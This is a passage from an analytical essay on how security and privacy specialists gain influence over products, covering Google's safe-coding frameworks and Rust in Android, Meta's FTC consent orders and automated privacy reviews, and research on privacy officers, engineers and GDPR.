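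*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* reports that a large application such as Gmail tended to have tens of script-injection flaws a year in the early 2010s. By 2024 the total for all the applications built on Google's protected frameworks was in the low single digits, and some of those flaws were in old components that had been exempted. Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, gives an even lower figure of less than one report a year across hundreds of applications, though the two figures may cover different sets of applications. The fall is large on either figure, and outsiders had good reason to keep looking for these flaws, as Google has paid millions of dollars for reports of them.

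### Android and Rust

Google's Android team used the same idea against memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. The buffer overruns that Microsoft's scanners looked for are one kind. In another, a program uses a piece of memory after releasing it. For example, an engineer might add a line that releases a block of memory without knowing that code elsewhere still uses it. An attacker may be able to exploit this to take over the program. The older languages C and C++ rely on engineers to avoid such mistakes. In Rust, a newer language suited to the same low-level work, the compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might misuse it.

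Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages because memory-safety flaws were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. It left most of the old code in place and only fixed bugs in it. Old code is safer than new code because people have had years to find and fix its flaws. If flaws survive for λ years on average and are found at a steady rate, the fraction still present after t years is e^(−t/λ). Google used an average of 2.5 years in a 2024 simulation. With that average, five-year-old code still has e^(−2), or about 14%, of its original flaws, which makes it roughly 7.4 times safer than new code by this measure. With the longer lifetimes that a study of open-source software found, it would be 3.4 times safer.

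Most memory-safety flaws are therefore in code that engineers have recently written or changed. If new code stops adding flaws, the total falls as people keep fixing the old ones. In the simulation, the amount of code doubled every six years and the switch to memory-safe languages took ten years. By the end there was more unsafe code than at the start, but far fewer memory-safety flaws.

Android has followed much the same path. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, despite a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common. Google counted 27 memory-safety flaws by September 2024 and expected 36 for the full year. Unsafe languages still account for more than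 70% of Android's platform code, according to the Android Open Source Project's *memory safety* page.

Vander Stoep, who works on Android security, also reports that Android had about 5 million lines of Rust in 2025, and that the team had found one potential memory-safety flaw, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically for C and C++. Engineers spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ ones, and had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. If these figures are right, product teams have a reason to prefer Rust even if they don't care about security, and security specialists no longer need to ask them to give anything up.

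### How far to trust the figures

All of this evidence comes from people who built or promoted the tools, and some of the comparisons are stronger than others. The one on flaw density rests on a single flaw in fairly new code, where others may still be hidden. But even if fifty more turned up, Rust would have only about 10 flaws per million lines, a hundredth of the historical figure for C and C++.

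The figures on rollbacks and review time are easier to doubt. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Android's own engineers, many of whom work in both languages, so a difference in skill probably can't explain the whole gap. However, engineers may tend to use Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for changes to old code that many other programs depend on. Those changes would be riskier in any language. Engineers who choose Rust may also be more careful to begin with. Rust's real advantage could therefore be much smaller than fourfold.

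Google does not seem to have published a memory-safety share for 2026. It patched 129 Android flaws in March, the most in one month since April 2018 (CyberScoop), 216 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*) and 85 in December (The Hacker News, 2026, *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE*). These totals cover flaws of every kind, so they can't show whether the memory-safety share rose or fell. They are also hard to compare with earlier months because, since July 2025, Google has reserved its monthly updates for the most dangerous flaws and fixed the rest quarterly (heise online, *Patchday Android*).

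Google also decides which reports count as vulnerabilities. In *justafewbugs*, an account of his dealings with Google, the independent researcher Li-Yates (2026) alleges that the company closed eight of his reports as duplicates or non-vulnerabilities, then fixed the flaws in code it shipped. He has a grievance, having received $250 for 95 reports. Even if he is right, the closures would distort the memory-safety share only if Google dismissed reports of memory-safety flaws more readily than other reports, and genuine duplicates would already be in the count. Outsiders cannot easily check how Google classifies reports.

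### What the approach needs, and what it cannot reach

Google was unusually well placed to do this. Wang and colleagues list four conditions that make the approach easier: compulsory review of all code, a single code repository that a small security team can read, a rule that designated people must approve changes to certain files, and one build system for everybody. In a company where each team chooses its own tools, specialists would have to persuade each team separately. Google has less control over the companies that make Android phones. The one potential flaw in Android's Rust code could not have been exploited on phones with Scudo, a protective memory allocator, but Google is still trying to make Scudo mandatory for its partners.

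The approach also took patience. Kern writes that Google's security engineers developed it over more than a decade. A small team now supports thousands of engineers, but Google had to fund the libraries before it had company-wide results to justify them.

The specialists also had to define the harm precisely enough for a compiler to check. Kern gives the example of database queries, which attackers can hijack in much the same way as web pages. Google's rule is that the text of a query may come only from the program's own source code, and the program must send anything a user types separately. This forbids some harmless queries, but a compiler can enforce it, whereas no compiler can check that a query is "safely constructed". Hundreds of applications use the protected database functions, and nobody has reported this kind of flaw in them for more than ten years.

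The protection only covers honest mistakes. A malicious programmer could get around the database rule by rebuilding an attacker's text one character at a time from characters in the source code, though Kern thinks a trusted colleague is very unlikely to write anything so obviously wrong. The checks also can't catch some honest mistakes. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) notes that programs in Rust can still contain logic errors, where the engineer has told the program to do the wrong thing. For instance, Google's frameworks can make every request go through a permission check, but the product team still has to decide who should have permission.

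Google's security engineers gained a great deal of control over how product teams write code. Their accounts do not mention stopping a launch or persuading a team to drop a feature, and the tools are little help with either. A stricter compiler would not have helped Andrew Harris at Microsoft, who needed someone with authority over the product to accept the consequences of warning customers.

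## Privacy at Facebook and Meta under government orders

Google's security engineers gained control through tools they built, while privacy staff at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, gained much of theirs from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. The company has agreed to two FTC consent orders, the first of which required a privacy programme but left most of its contents to Facebook. The second, signed in 2019, set out in detail how Facebook must review its products and who must vouch for the programme. In 2025 Meta began automating most of these reviews and then cut some of the staff who worked on them. The order does not clearly forbid either.

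### The first order and Cambridge Analytica

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking several promises to its users. According to Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission*, users could restrict their information to "Friends Only", but apps their friends used could still get it. Facebook had also made public some information users had set to private, and users' photos stayed accessible after they deleted their accounts.

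Facebook settled that year, and the order became final in July 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting how private users' information was and required their consent before Facebook shared the information more widely than their settings allowed. According to EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*, Facebook also had to block access to a deleted account's material within 30 days, run a comprehensive privacy programme and have outside auditors certify it every two years for 20 years. Each violation could cost up to $16,000.

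The Cambridge Analytica affair showed how little this had changed the product. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered a personality quiz on Facebook that collected data about the people who took it and about their friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The quiz collected the friends' data through the same access that the FTC had complained about in 2011. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end this access, but the FTC later alleged that apps kept it for at least another year, according to a summary by the legal education site Quimbee.

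By the time the affair became a scandal in March 2018, Facebook had been under the order for more than five years. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data and about what outside companies could see, and had never set up a programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

### What the second order added

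The new settlement cost Facebook $5 billion, and a federal court approved it in April 2020. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) sets terms that last at least 20 years.

Facebook must conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. Suppose an Instagram team wants to suggest new friends to people by comparing the address books on their phones. The review must assess the risks, the safeguards and whether users will get enough notice. If the feature presents a material risk, as this one probably would, Facebook must also write a statement covering what information it collects, how users consent and what could go wrong, such as a therapist's patients appearing in one another's suggestions. The statement must also list any other known safeguards Facebook rejected, such as comparing fewer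 contacts, and give the reason for each. Every quarter Facebook must send these statements and a list of all its review decisions to an outside assessor and to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The FTC can ask for copies of the statements.

Designated compliance officers run the programme, and one of them must be the company's chief privacy officer for product. The FTC (2019) allowed only a new privacy committee of the board to remove them from this role, so Zuckerberg cannot dismiss them.

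The committee consists of independent directors, whom a separate nominating committee recommends. It meets at least four times a year, hears from management about privacy risks and talks to the assessor without management present. Shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to remove a member for privacy decisions made in good faith. In 2019 Zuckerberg held a majority but less than two-thirds, so he could not remove a member for such decisions by himself.

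Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole. A false certification exposes them to personal penalties. However, Zuckerberg may rely on what he already knows, on certificates from the staff who run the programme and on reports that others prepare for him, so he doesn't have to find out much for himself. This may still give privacy staff some leverage, since a manager who refuses to sign a certificate leaves him without a document he needs.

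Facebook chooses the assessor, but the privacy committee and the FTC must approve the choice. The assessor checks whether the programme works and identifies its weaknesses, first after six months and then every two years. The assessor may not base its findings primarily on management's assurances, which suggests that the FTC thought the earlier auditors had been too trusting.

The order probably helped privacy staff most by keeping them informed, because a product team could no longer bypass them without putting the company in breach. Their most senior colleague also had unusual protection from dismissal, and they could reach the board indirectly through the assessor. But the order doesn't give them a veto. It refers to the "decision or recommendation" that results from a review, so Facebook can treat an objection as advice, much as a European company can treat its data protection officer's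 warnings. The Instagram team could record that comparing fewer contacts would produce fewer suggestions, and launch as planned. A reckless enough launch could breach the order, which requires safeguards that control material risks, but the FTC would have to discover and prove the breach afterwards.

The order protects the compliance officers but not the reviewers who work for them. It sets no minimum number of reviewers and does not require a human to do the reviews. It also directs Facebook to adjust the programme when more efficient technology for controlling the risks becomes available.

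Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, dissented because they thought the fine and the remedies were too weak. The law firm Hunton quotes Chopra's complaint that the settlement gave Facebook's officers and directors "a gift of immunity" for failing to ensure compliance with the first order.

### Evidence from inside the company

In *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020), Facebook claimed that the agreement had already changed how it built products. Meta has since said it has spent billions of dollars on privacy, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). Spending that much suggests that the company took the order seriously, but it doesn't show which products changed as a result.

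NPR's description of the old reviews, in which an update could not reach Meta's billions of users until risk assessors had approved it, is better evidence. This gave reviewers more power than the order required. But the order does not require Meta to publish the reviewers' decisions, so outsiders can't count the products they stopped or changed.

Reviewers also had to work with systems that made some privacy promises hard to keep. In a 2021 memo, which Motherboard published in 2022, privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising business warned that the company lacked adequate control over how its systems used data. They compared the problem to pouring ink into a lake, because once data from different sources had mixed, nobody could easily separate it or work out where it had gone. They therefore doubted that Facebook could confidently promise not to use a particular kind of data for a particular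 purpose. Facebook replied that the memo did not describe all its privacy controls or show that it was breaking any rules.

A witness in a later FTC investigation described a similar difficulty, according to the agency's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*. The witness testified that to be sure a feature had never used some data, you had to "make your way down the long tail of things", including systems that few people used. This limits what even a powerful reviewer can achieve. A reviewer could approve the address-book feature on condition that the advertising system never uses the contacts, but the condition would do little if nobody could trace them.

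The same FTC document describes a promise that Facebook did break. In response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Zuckerberg announced that apps would lose access to the data of anyone who had not used them for three months. Facebook built a check to enforce this, but the check missed some requests, which again let apps reach people's data through their friends. An engineer noticed the mistake in June 2020, about two years after the feature launched, and Facebook notified the FTC 13 days later. The new order, which had taken effect that April, may have encouraged the prompt report.

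### The 2023 allegations

The consulting firm Protiviti became the assessor and finished its first report in mid-2021. It found the programme's foundations in place but concluded that "substantial additional work is required", according to the news service MLex. Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, sent the report to the FTC with a letter calling the order "a watershed moment". Publicly, Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) said the agreement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy.

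In May 2023 the FTC used the assessor's report against Meta. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* alleged that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy programme and had misled users about the three-month limit on apps. It also accused Meta of misleading parents about Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13. Parents were supposed to approve every contact, but coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved.

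Some of this is weak evidence about the second order. Facebook fixed the last of the Messenger Kids errors in July 2019, before the new programme existed, and Protiviti's report covered only the programme's first six months. The FTC blacked out its findings on product reviews, so the public can't tell whether product teams had ignored the reviewers or the reviewers had missed problems. Meta (2024) answered that it had addressed all the assessor's 2021 findings and that the assessor's 2023 report affirmed the programme's design. Much of Meta's supporting argument is also hidden from the public.

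The FTC proposed two remedies that would have directly affected Meta's products. One would have barred Meta from making money from information about users under 18. The other would have barred it from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have given an outside firm, rather than Meta's own privacy staff, a veto over releases across the company. Burstein, Hutnik and Villafranco (2023), in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, objected to giving the assessor so much control over launches and criticised the FTC for using its own administrative process instead of going to federal court.

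Meta made a similar argument in court. The judge who had approved the settlement ruled that he had no continuing jurisdiction over it, but an appeals court reversed him in May 2025 (MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). The parties were still arguing over jurisdiction in November 2026, three and a half years after the FTC proposed its remedies. That month, a lawyer for Meta told a judge that only his court, not the FTC, had authority over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

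### Automating the reviews

During this dispute, Meta changed how the reviews worked. Internal documents that NPR obtained in May 2025 described a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments, which covered harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content as well as privacy. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" that identified the risks and set requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself would verify that it had met the requirements. Humans would still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product teams would decide when to involve them.

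Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues" and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. An employee close to the process said the reviewers "provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong" and called the change "fairly irresponsible."

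The job cuts came on 23 October 2025. Meta did not say how many jobs it cut (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*), but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported more than 100. Protti told staff that Meta had standardised its reviews enough for technology to handle many routine decisions, which would free its teams for "the most complex and high-impact challenges". A spokesman said the restructuring reflected "the maturity of our program" (Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*). Four years earlier, the assessor had called for more investment so that the programme could mature.

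Protti was the company's best-protected privacy specialist, because the order protected him from dismissal by Zuckerberg. He may have examined the new system and judged it sound. Protection from dismissal may also do little to make a senior executive resist what the rest of the company wants.

Meta's push to replace staff with AI continued in 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* describes a plan from January to shrink many teams drastically. Meta did not carry out most of the plan, but it laid off staff across the company in May, while planning to spend $125 billion to $145 billion that year, much of it on AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The Pragmatic Engineer also reports a flaw that let anyone take over an Instagram account, including Barack Obama's, by asking an AI bot to replace the owner's email address. No public evidence links this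 flaw to the automated reviews, but a person whose job was to imagine misuse might well have thought of it.

### Who sees the hard cases

Meta has a reasonable argument for automation. The order covers every modified product, and Meta changes its apps constantly, so it must produce many low-stakes reviews. Time that reviewers spend approving trivial changes is time they can't spend on riskier ones, such as the address-book feature. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could cut duplicated effort, although she wanted people to keep a check on it.

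Google's compiler checks also automated routine decisions and left the exceptions to experts. But the compiler examines the code itself, whereas Meta's system, as NPR described it, relied on the product team's answers to a questionnaire, and the team strongly influenced whether an expert would review the project. A team can overlook a risk because it lacks the expertise to recognise it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not primarily judge them on privacy. He said that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises", which the legal scholar Ari Waldman would call symbolic compliance.

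Protti's memo also mentioned investment in "global technical controls". If these controls enforce privacy rules inside Meta's systems, for example by stopping advertising software from reading people's address books, they are closer to Google's approach. They could then protect users more reliably than a reviewer who has to trust a product team's assurances.

It is less clear how much expertise Meta lost. The cuts affected programme managers and staff in shared services, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*, and some of them may never have judged a product. But the reviewers who stayed lost authority, even if they gained time, because most product teams no longer needed their approval. In the European Union, where Meta faces stricter rules, the documents indicated that its Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about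 products and user data. This suggests that Meta was more willing to remove human review where the law was less strict.

### Ordering a process and ordering a product

A regulator can use an order to compel things it can check from documents. The FTC can find out whether Meta held a review, whether the board committee met and whether Zuckerberg signed, but it would find it much harder to judge whether a reviewer's objection should have prevailed or what a better product would have looked like. The 2019 order also defined risk mainly as unauthorised access to information or unauthorised use of it, so the required risk assessments could miss harm from uses that people had technically accepted. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* from 2023 would have added emotional distress, discrimination and manipulation to that definition.

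In October 2026 two senators began investigating allegations that Meta's smart glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without their consent, and that Meta trains AI on the images (Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*). A new product of this kind should have had a written privacy review, but Meta could have completed the review in full and still sold the glasses in the same form.

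The order affected products more directly where it specified a change. Facebook had used phone numbers that people provided for account security to target advertisements, and the order banned this for numbers Facebook already held. The order also required Facebook to delete certain users' face recognition templates unless those users gave explicit consent. In November 2021 Meta went further and announced that it would shut down Facebook's face recognition system and delete the templates of more than a billion people, though lawsuits over the technology had also become expensive. Privacy specialists did not have to persuade product teams to make the two changes that the order specified.

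State governments have since sought much larger sums and more specific changes. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving the public about its privacy practices, five times the FTC's penalty (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). Florida's attorney general wants a court to make Meta verify users' ages and curb addictive features, and argues that a recent $17.1 billion settlement with other states proves that Meta can do so (Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*). But officials who specify a product's design may choose a bad one. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Greene (2026) argues in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* that the states' settlement will make social media worse for everyone, especially teenagers.

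## Privacy officers and privacy engineers: two rival accounts of their power

Meta's privacy reviewers owed much of their authority to a government order, but most companies have never been under one. Two studies of the power of privacy staff more generally reached very different conclusions. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed chief privacy officers and found that they helped set company strategy. Ari Waldman interviewed the engineers who designed the products, several of whom had never met anyone from the privacy office.

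### What the officers said

In the early 1990s, American companies mostly left privacy to mid-level managers. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) quotes one manager who told an earlier researcher that "we don't usually know the right answer, we just try something". By 2012 many companies had a chief privacy officer, and the profession's main association had more than 12,000 members. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, so something else must have caused the change.

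Bamberger and Mulligan asked academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners and journalists which privacy officers led the field, then interviewed the officers who were named, usually for about two hours. The American part of the research covered nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*. The project grew to more than 100 interviews in five countries, including some with engineers at the officers' companies. The researchers also read organisation charts and internal procedures. They wanted to learn what leading officers did, and they did not expect their findings to hold for companies in general.

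Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, depends on the law being vague. The Federal Trade Commission punished "unfair and deceptive" practices without listing them in advance, and state laws forced companies to announce data breaches, which journalists then reported. Executives could not look up what they had to do, so they relied on someone who could predict what regulators and customers would object to. One privacy officer's bosses asked for a wonderful privacy programme "and you tell us what that means". Bamberger and Mulligan also credit pressure from campaigners and the growth of the profession.

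The officers spent about half their time with people outside their companies. They learned what other companies did and used it to argue for changes at their own, because a request for half a million dollars would have failed on the officer's word alone. Inside their companies, they tried to make the heads of business units answerable for privacy. One officer had 20 full-time staff, plus 300 people who worked on privacy within their own business units.

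The best evidence for this explanation is the comparison between countries. Germany, France and Spain all had to follow the same European directive, but only the German privacy leaders had as much power as the American ones. French regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant, which left company officers little to interpret. German law had long required most companies of any size to appoint a data protection officer who reported to management. The German officers said this gave many of them some standing, but that they gained their full role only after publicity, penalties and breaches made executives worry about the company's reputation. The appointment requirement had not changed. The German officers also had an unusual ally in the works councils, elected bodies that represent employees and must agree to many uses of staff data.

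Most of this evidence is about the officers' position, not the products. In an interview with the privacy scholar Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan gave Yahoo as an example of a company whose decisions changed. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. After lawsuits and a hostile congressional hearing, Yahoo strengthened its privacy staff and started a human rights programme. When the National Security Agency later demanded customers' information, Yahoo fought the demand in a secret court. The scandal might have made Yahoo more cautious even without the new staff, though somebody still had to recognise the demand as a human rights problem.

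Any influence the staff had did not last. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software the previous year to search all incoming email on behalf of American intelligence. Its security chief, Alex Stamos, reportedly resigned after discovering that executives had left him out of the decision. Yahoo called the report misleading.

### What the engineers said

In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) investigated whether the officers' ideas reached the people who wrote the code. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed nearly 80 people who designed technology products. He found about a third of his interviewees through other interviewees and approached others at conferences. The article draws on interviews with 40 technologists and lawyers, and he does not claim that they represent their professions.

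The officers had talked about customers' trust and expectations. The engineers mostly thought privacy meant telling users what would happen to their data, or encrypting it. One said many of his colleagues believed that "if I encrypt the data, it's private". An engineer who believed this would miss a serious problem with the address-book feature from Meta's hypothetical review, because Instagram could encrypt every contact perfectly and still suggest a therapist's patients to one another.

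Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case in a five-minute video. Several had never met a privacy specialist at work. Their teams were mostly engineers, led by engineers who reported to other engineers, and they settled privacy questions by intuition. Company lawyers said they were always available, but they waited for the designers to come to them, and an engineer who didn't recognise a privacy problem had no reason to go.

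Google had a privacy team whose members were supposed to work alongside designers, much as the leading officers recommended. Former employees told Waldman that between 2010 and 2016 the team often acted more like a separate department, approving products at the end and checking mainly whether they could be hacked. One engineer remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Three interviewees felt that the team did not want to get in the way of design. These are the recollections of a few people, but the team they describe differs sharply from Google's security engineers, whose compiler checks automatically blocked code that failed them.

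Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2018), in *Engineering Privacy by Design*, interviewed only six senior engineers but found that they similarly lacked control over privacy and responsibility for it. They also cite an earlier survey of 1,076 IT professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands. Almost all said they would speak up if they disagreed with a decision about personal data, but three quarters would go along with it, and only 12% would refuse to carry it out. A privacy officer therefore can't expect engineers to resist an order from their managers, but the same engineers would probably build a product that protects privacy if their managers asked for it.

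### How far the interviewees explain the disagreement

Both accounts can be true of the same company. A privacy officer may meet the board every quarter while an engineer goes a year without hearing from the privacy office. Waldman says he is asking whether the officers' aims have reached the products, not contradicting Bamberger and Mulligan.

The two projects also studied different kinds of company. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose admired officers, mostly at large companies, while Waldman included people from start-ups. He cites the early version of Snapchat, whose supposedly disappearing messages were easy to save, as an example of a badly designed product. That example may reflect the lack of privacy staff at young companies more than powerful officers losing arguments. But the choice of companies can't fully explain the different findings, because Waldman heard similar complaints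 from people who had worked at Google and Facebook, which had plenty of privacy staff.

Each group of interviewees could be mistaken in a predictable way. Privacy officers have a reason to describe their jobs as important. In the *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), nine in ten respondents were at least somewhat confident in their own organisation's privacy programme, but their confidence is weak evidence of what the programme achieved. Engineers may not notice influence that came before their work began. If an officer had persuaded executives to abandon the address-book feature, no engineer would have been asked to build it.

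Waldman's evidence is closer to the design decisions, since engineers know what they built and who asked them to change it. Bamberger and Mulligan show convincingly that privacy officers had access to executives, but give fewer examples of how the officers used it. Waldman agrees with them about regulators, and found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were better at building privacy into their designs. He also told the IAPP, the privacy profession's association, that the biggest difference between companies was how strongly they endorsed their own privacy procedures.

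### When paperwork counts as compliance

Waldman later came to think that better communication would not solve the problem. His *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys, internal documents and observation of design work. Many of the privacy staff he met sincerely wanted to protect users, but executives set their agendas, controlled their budgets and decided whom they reported to. Even without bad faith on anyone's part, staff who spent much of their time on assessments, audits and training records gradually came to treat complete paperwork as proof that the company was obeying the law.

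This argument draws on legal endogeneity, a theory the sociologist Lauren Edelman developed by studying American employment law. Legislators banned discrimination but did not say exactly what employers had to do. Employers responded by setting up equal opportunity offices and complaints procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to one another until most large employers had them. Because courts found it difficult to tell whether an employer had discriminated but could easily check for a complaints procedure, they began to accept the procedure as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether it worked. Employers had therefore, in effect, helped to decide what the law required of them.

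In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) argues that the same thing is happening to privacy. Suppose a law requires "appropriate" safeguards for the address-book feature. The company creates an assessment form, and the product team fills it in. If a regulator accepts the completed form as an appropriate safeguard, the company can satisfy the law without changing the feature.

Bamberger and Mulligan thought vague law helped privacy officers because companies needed experts to interpret it. Waldman thought it helped companies, because they employ the experts and can favour interpretations that cost them little. The two views conflict most when protecting users would lose the company money. An officer has real power only if they can win the argument in those cases.

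Waldman's argument has two weaknesses. Invasive products don't prove that privacy staff achieved nothing, because the public never sees the worse versions they may have prevented. Regulators also don't always accept paperwork as proof of compliance, and can even use it against a company, as the Federal Trade Commission did to Meta with an assessor's report. They can use an officer's written objection in the same way, since it shows that the company knew about a danger and went ahead. This gives executives a reason to listen to the officer, but it may also give them a reason to keep objections out of writing.

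### What European law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, regulates both privacy specialists and products. Article 25 makes privacy by design a legal duty. A company must build in appropriate safeguards both when it decides how to use personal data and while it uses the data. By default, it may use only the data it needs for each purpose, and must limit how long it keeps the data and who can see it to what that purpose requires. It may not make someone's data available to an unlimited number of people unless that person chooses to allow it.

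The rule on defaults is fairly concrete, but the broader duty is not, because what counts as appropriate depends on the risks, the available technology and the cost. The duty also binds the company that decides how to use the data, not the supplier that wrote the software. The maximum fine for breaking Article 25 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is half the maximum for breaking the regulation's basic principles.

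Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies in Europe, has used Article 25 to penalize product designs. In November 2022 it fined Meta €265 million over search and contact-importing tools that let outsiders match phone numbers to Facebook profiles. Data on up to 533 million users had ended up online. In September 2023 it fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts were public by default.

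These cases are evidence that regulators look at more than files. But Meta changed its tools in 2019, and TikTok made under-16s' accounts private by default in January 2021, so the fines came more than two years after the changes. The fines may still have helped privacy staff win later arguments, because an officer who warns about a public default can now point to a very large fine.

Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR create the data protection officer, who has independence and access to top management but no veto. Companies must seek the officer's advice when they assess a high-risk use of data. The officer must have expert knowledge of data protection and can be an employee or an outside contractor. The officer can hold another job in the company only if it creates no conflict of interest.

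Regulators have enforced the rule on conflicts of interest. In 2022 Berlin's data protection authority fined a subsidiary of an online retail group €525,000 because its data protection officer also managed two companies that processed data for it, so he was supposed to check his own decisions. The authority had warned the company the year before. This kind of conflict is easy to prove from an organisation chart, but a company that listens to its officer and then ignores the advice has not broken the rules on the officer's independence.

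The ban on dismissing officers for doing their job still lets a company dismiss them for other reasons. The German company Leistritz dismissed its officer in 2018 during a reorganisation in which it planned to outsource the work. German law allowed dismissal only for serious cause, and in 2022 the European Court of Justice ruled that countries could offer this stronger protection. An officer in a country without such a law may have to show that a reorganisation was only a pretext.

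In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities jointly examined the working conditions of privacy officers and received more than 17,000 responses. Most were fairly positive about officers' knowledge and independence, but the authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular contact with top management. Conditions may be worse than the responses suggest, because officers and their employers were describing their own arrangements.

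Evidence that the law changed everyday design is harder to find. *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams* (Prybylo, Haghighi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 362 members of software teams in 23 countries in early 2023. Few used most of the recognised privacy-by-design methods. The survey found no noticeable regional difference in whether participants' companies had a chief privacy officer or assessed their products' effects on privacy. The researchers conclude that a company's culture matters more than regional law.

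The survey does not support so strong a conclusion. Only 132 participants were in the European Union or Britain, and American companies with European customers often have to follow European law too. The law could therefore have improved practice in both Europe and America without creating a difference between them. The low use of privacy by design is more worrying, because Article 25 had been in force for almost five years.

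### Hiring engineers as well as lawyers

Many companies now employ privacy engineers, who can do technical work that a lawyer usually can't. For the address-book feature, a lawyer might send the product team a memo about "data minimisation", while a privacy engineer might write a component that deletes each contact after comparing it, and a test that fails if the advertising system can read the list.

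Samarin, Rao Narla and colleagues interviewed 27 privacy engineers in the United States for *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (2025). Ethical conviction, curiosity and the prospect of a good career had drawn them to the work. Their duties, required skills and place in the organisation varied widely between companies. They struggled to turn abstract legal requirements into technical ones, and their companies' incentives often worked against them.

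Better training and shared tools should help with the first difficulty. Google's security engineers made progress once they had rules precise enough for a compiler to enforce, and some privacy rules, such as a limit on how long a company keeps data, could work the same way. But a compiler can't decide whether Instagram should use people's address books at all. Technical skill also doesn't change incentives, so a product manager whose bonus depends on new connections still has a reason to refuse the safer component.

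Yao, Cheng and Guo (2026), in *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law*, interviewed 12 user interface designers who already cared about privacy, some of whom they found through articles the designers had published on the subject. Their difficulties therefore can't be explained by indifference, as those of some of Waldman's engineers might be. The designers' biggest problems came from working with colleagues who had more power and resources and who could put business goals or technical development first. Half of the designers had less than five years' experience and several were freelancers, so some might have had trouble getting their way on any subject.

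## Usability in commercial software: influence through the business case

In most of the software industry, no law requires companies to employ usability specialists or take their advice, so the specialists have to persuade product teams. Since around 1990, their main argument has been that products that are easier to use make more money. This argument helped them get jobs and laboratories. But American regulators allege that the same reasoning led managers at Amazon to reject a clearer sign-up page because it led to fewer sign-ups.

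### Who pays for a bad design

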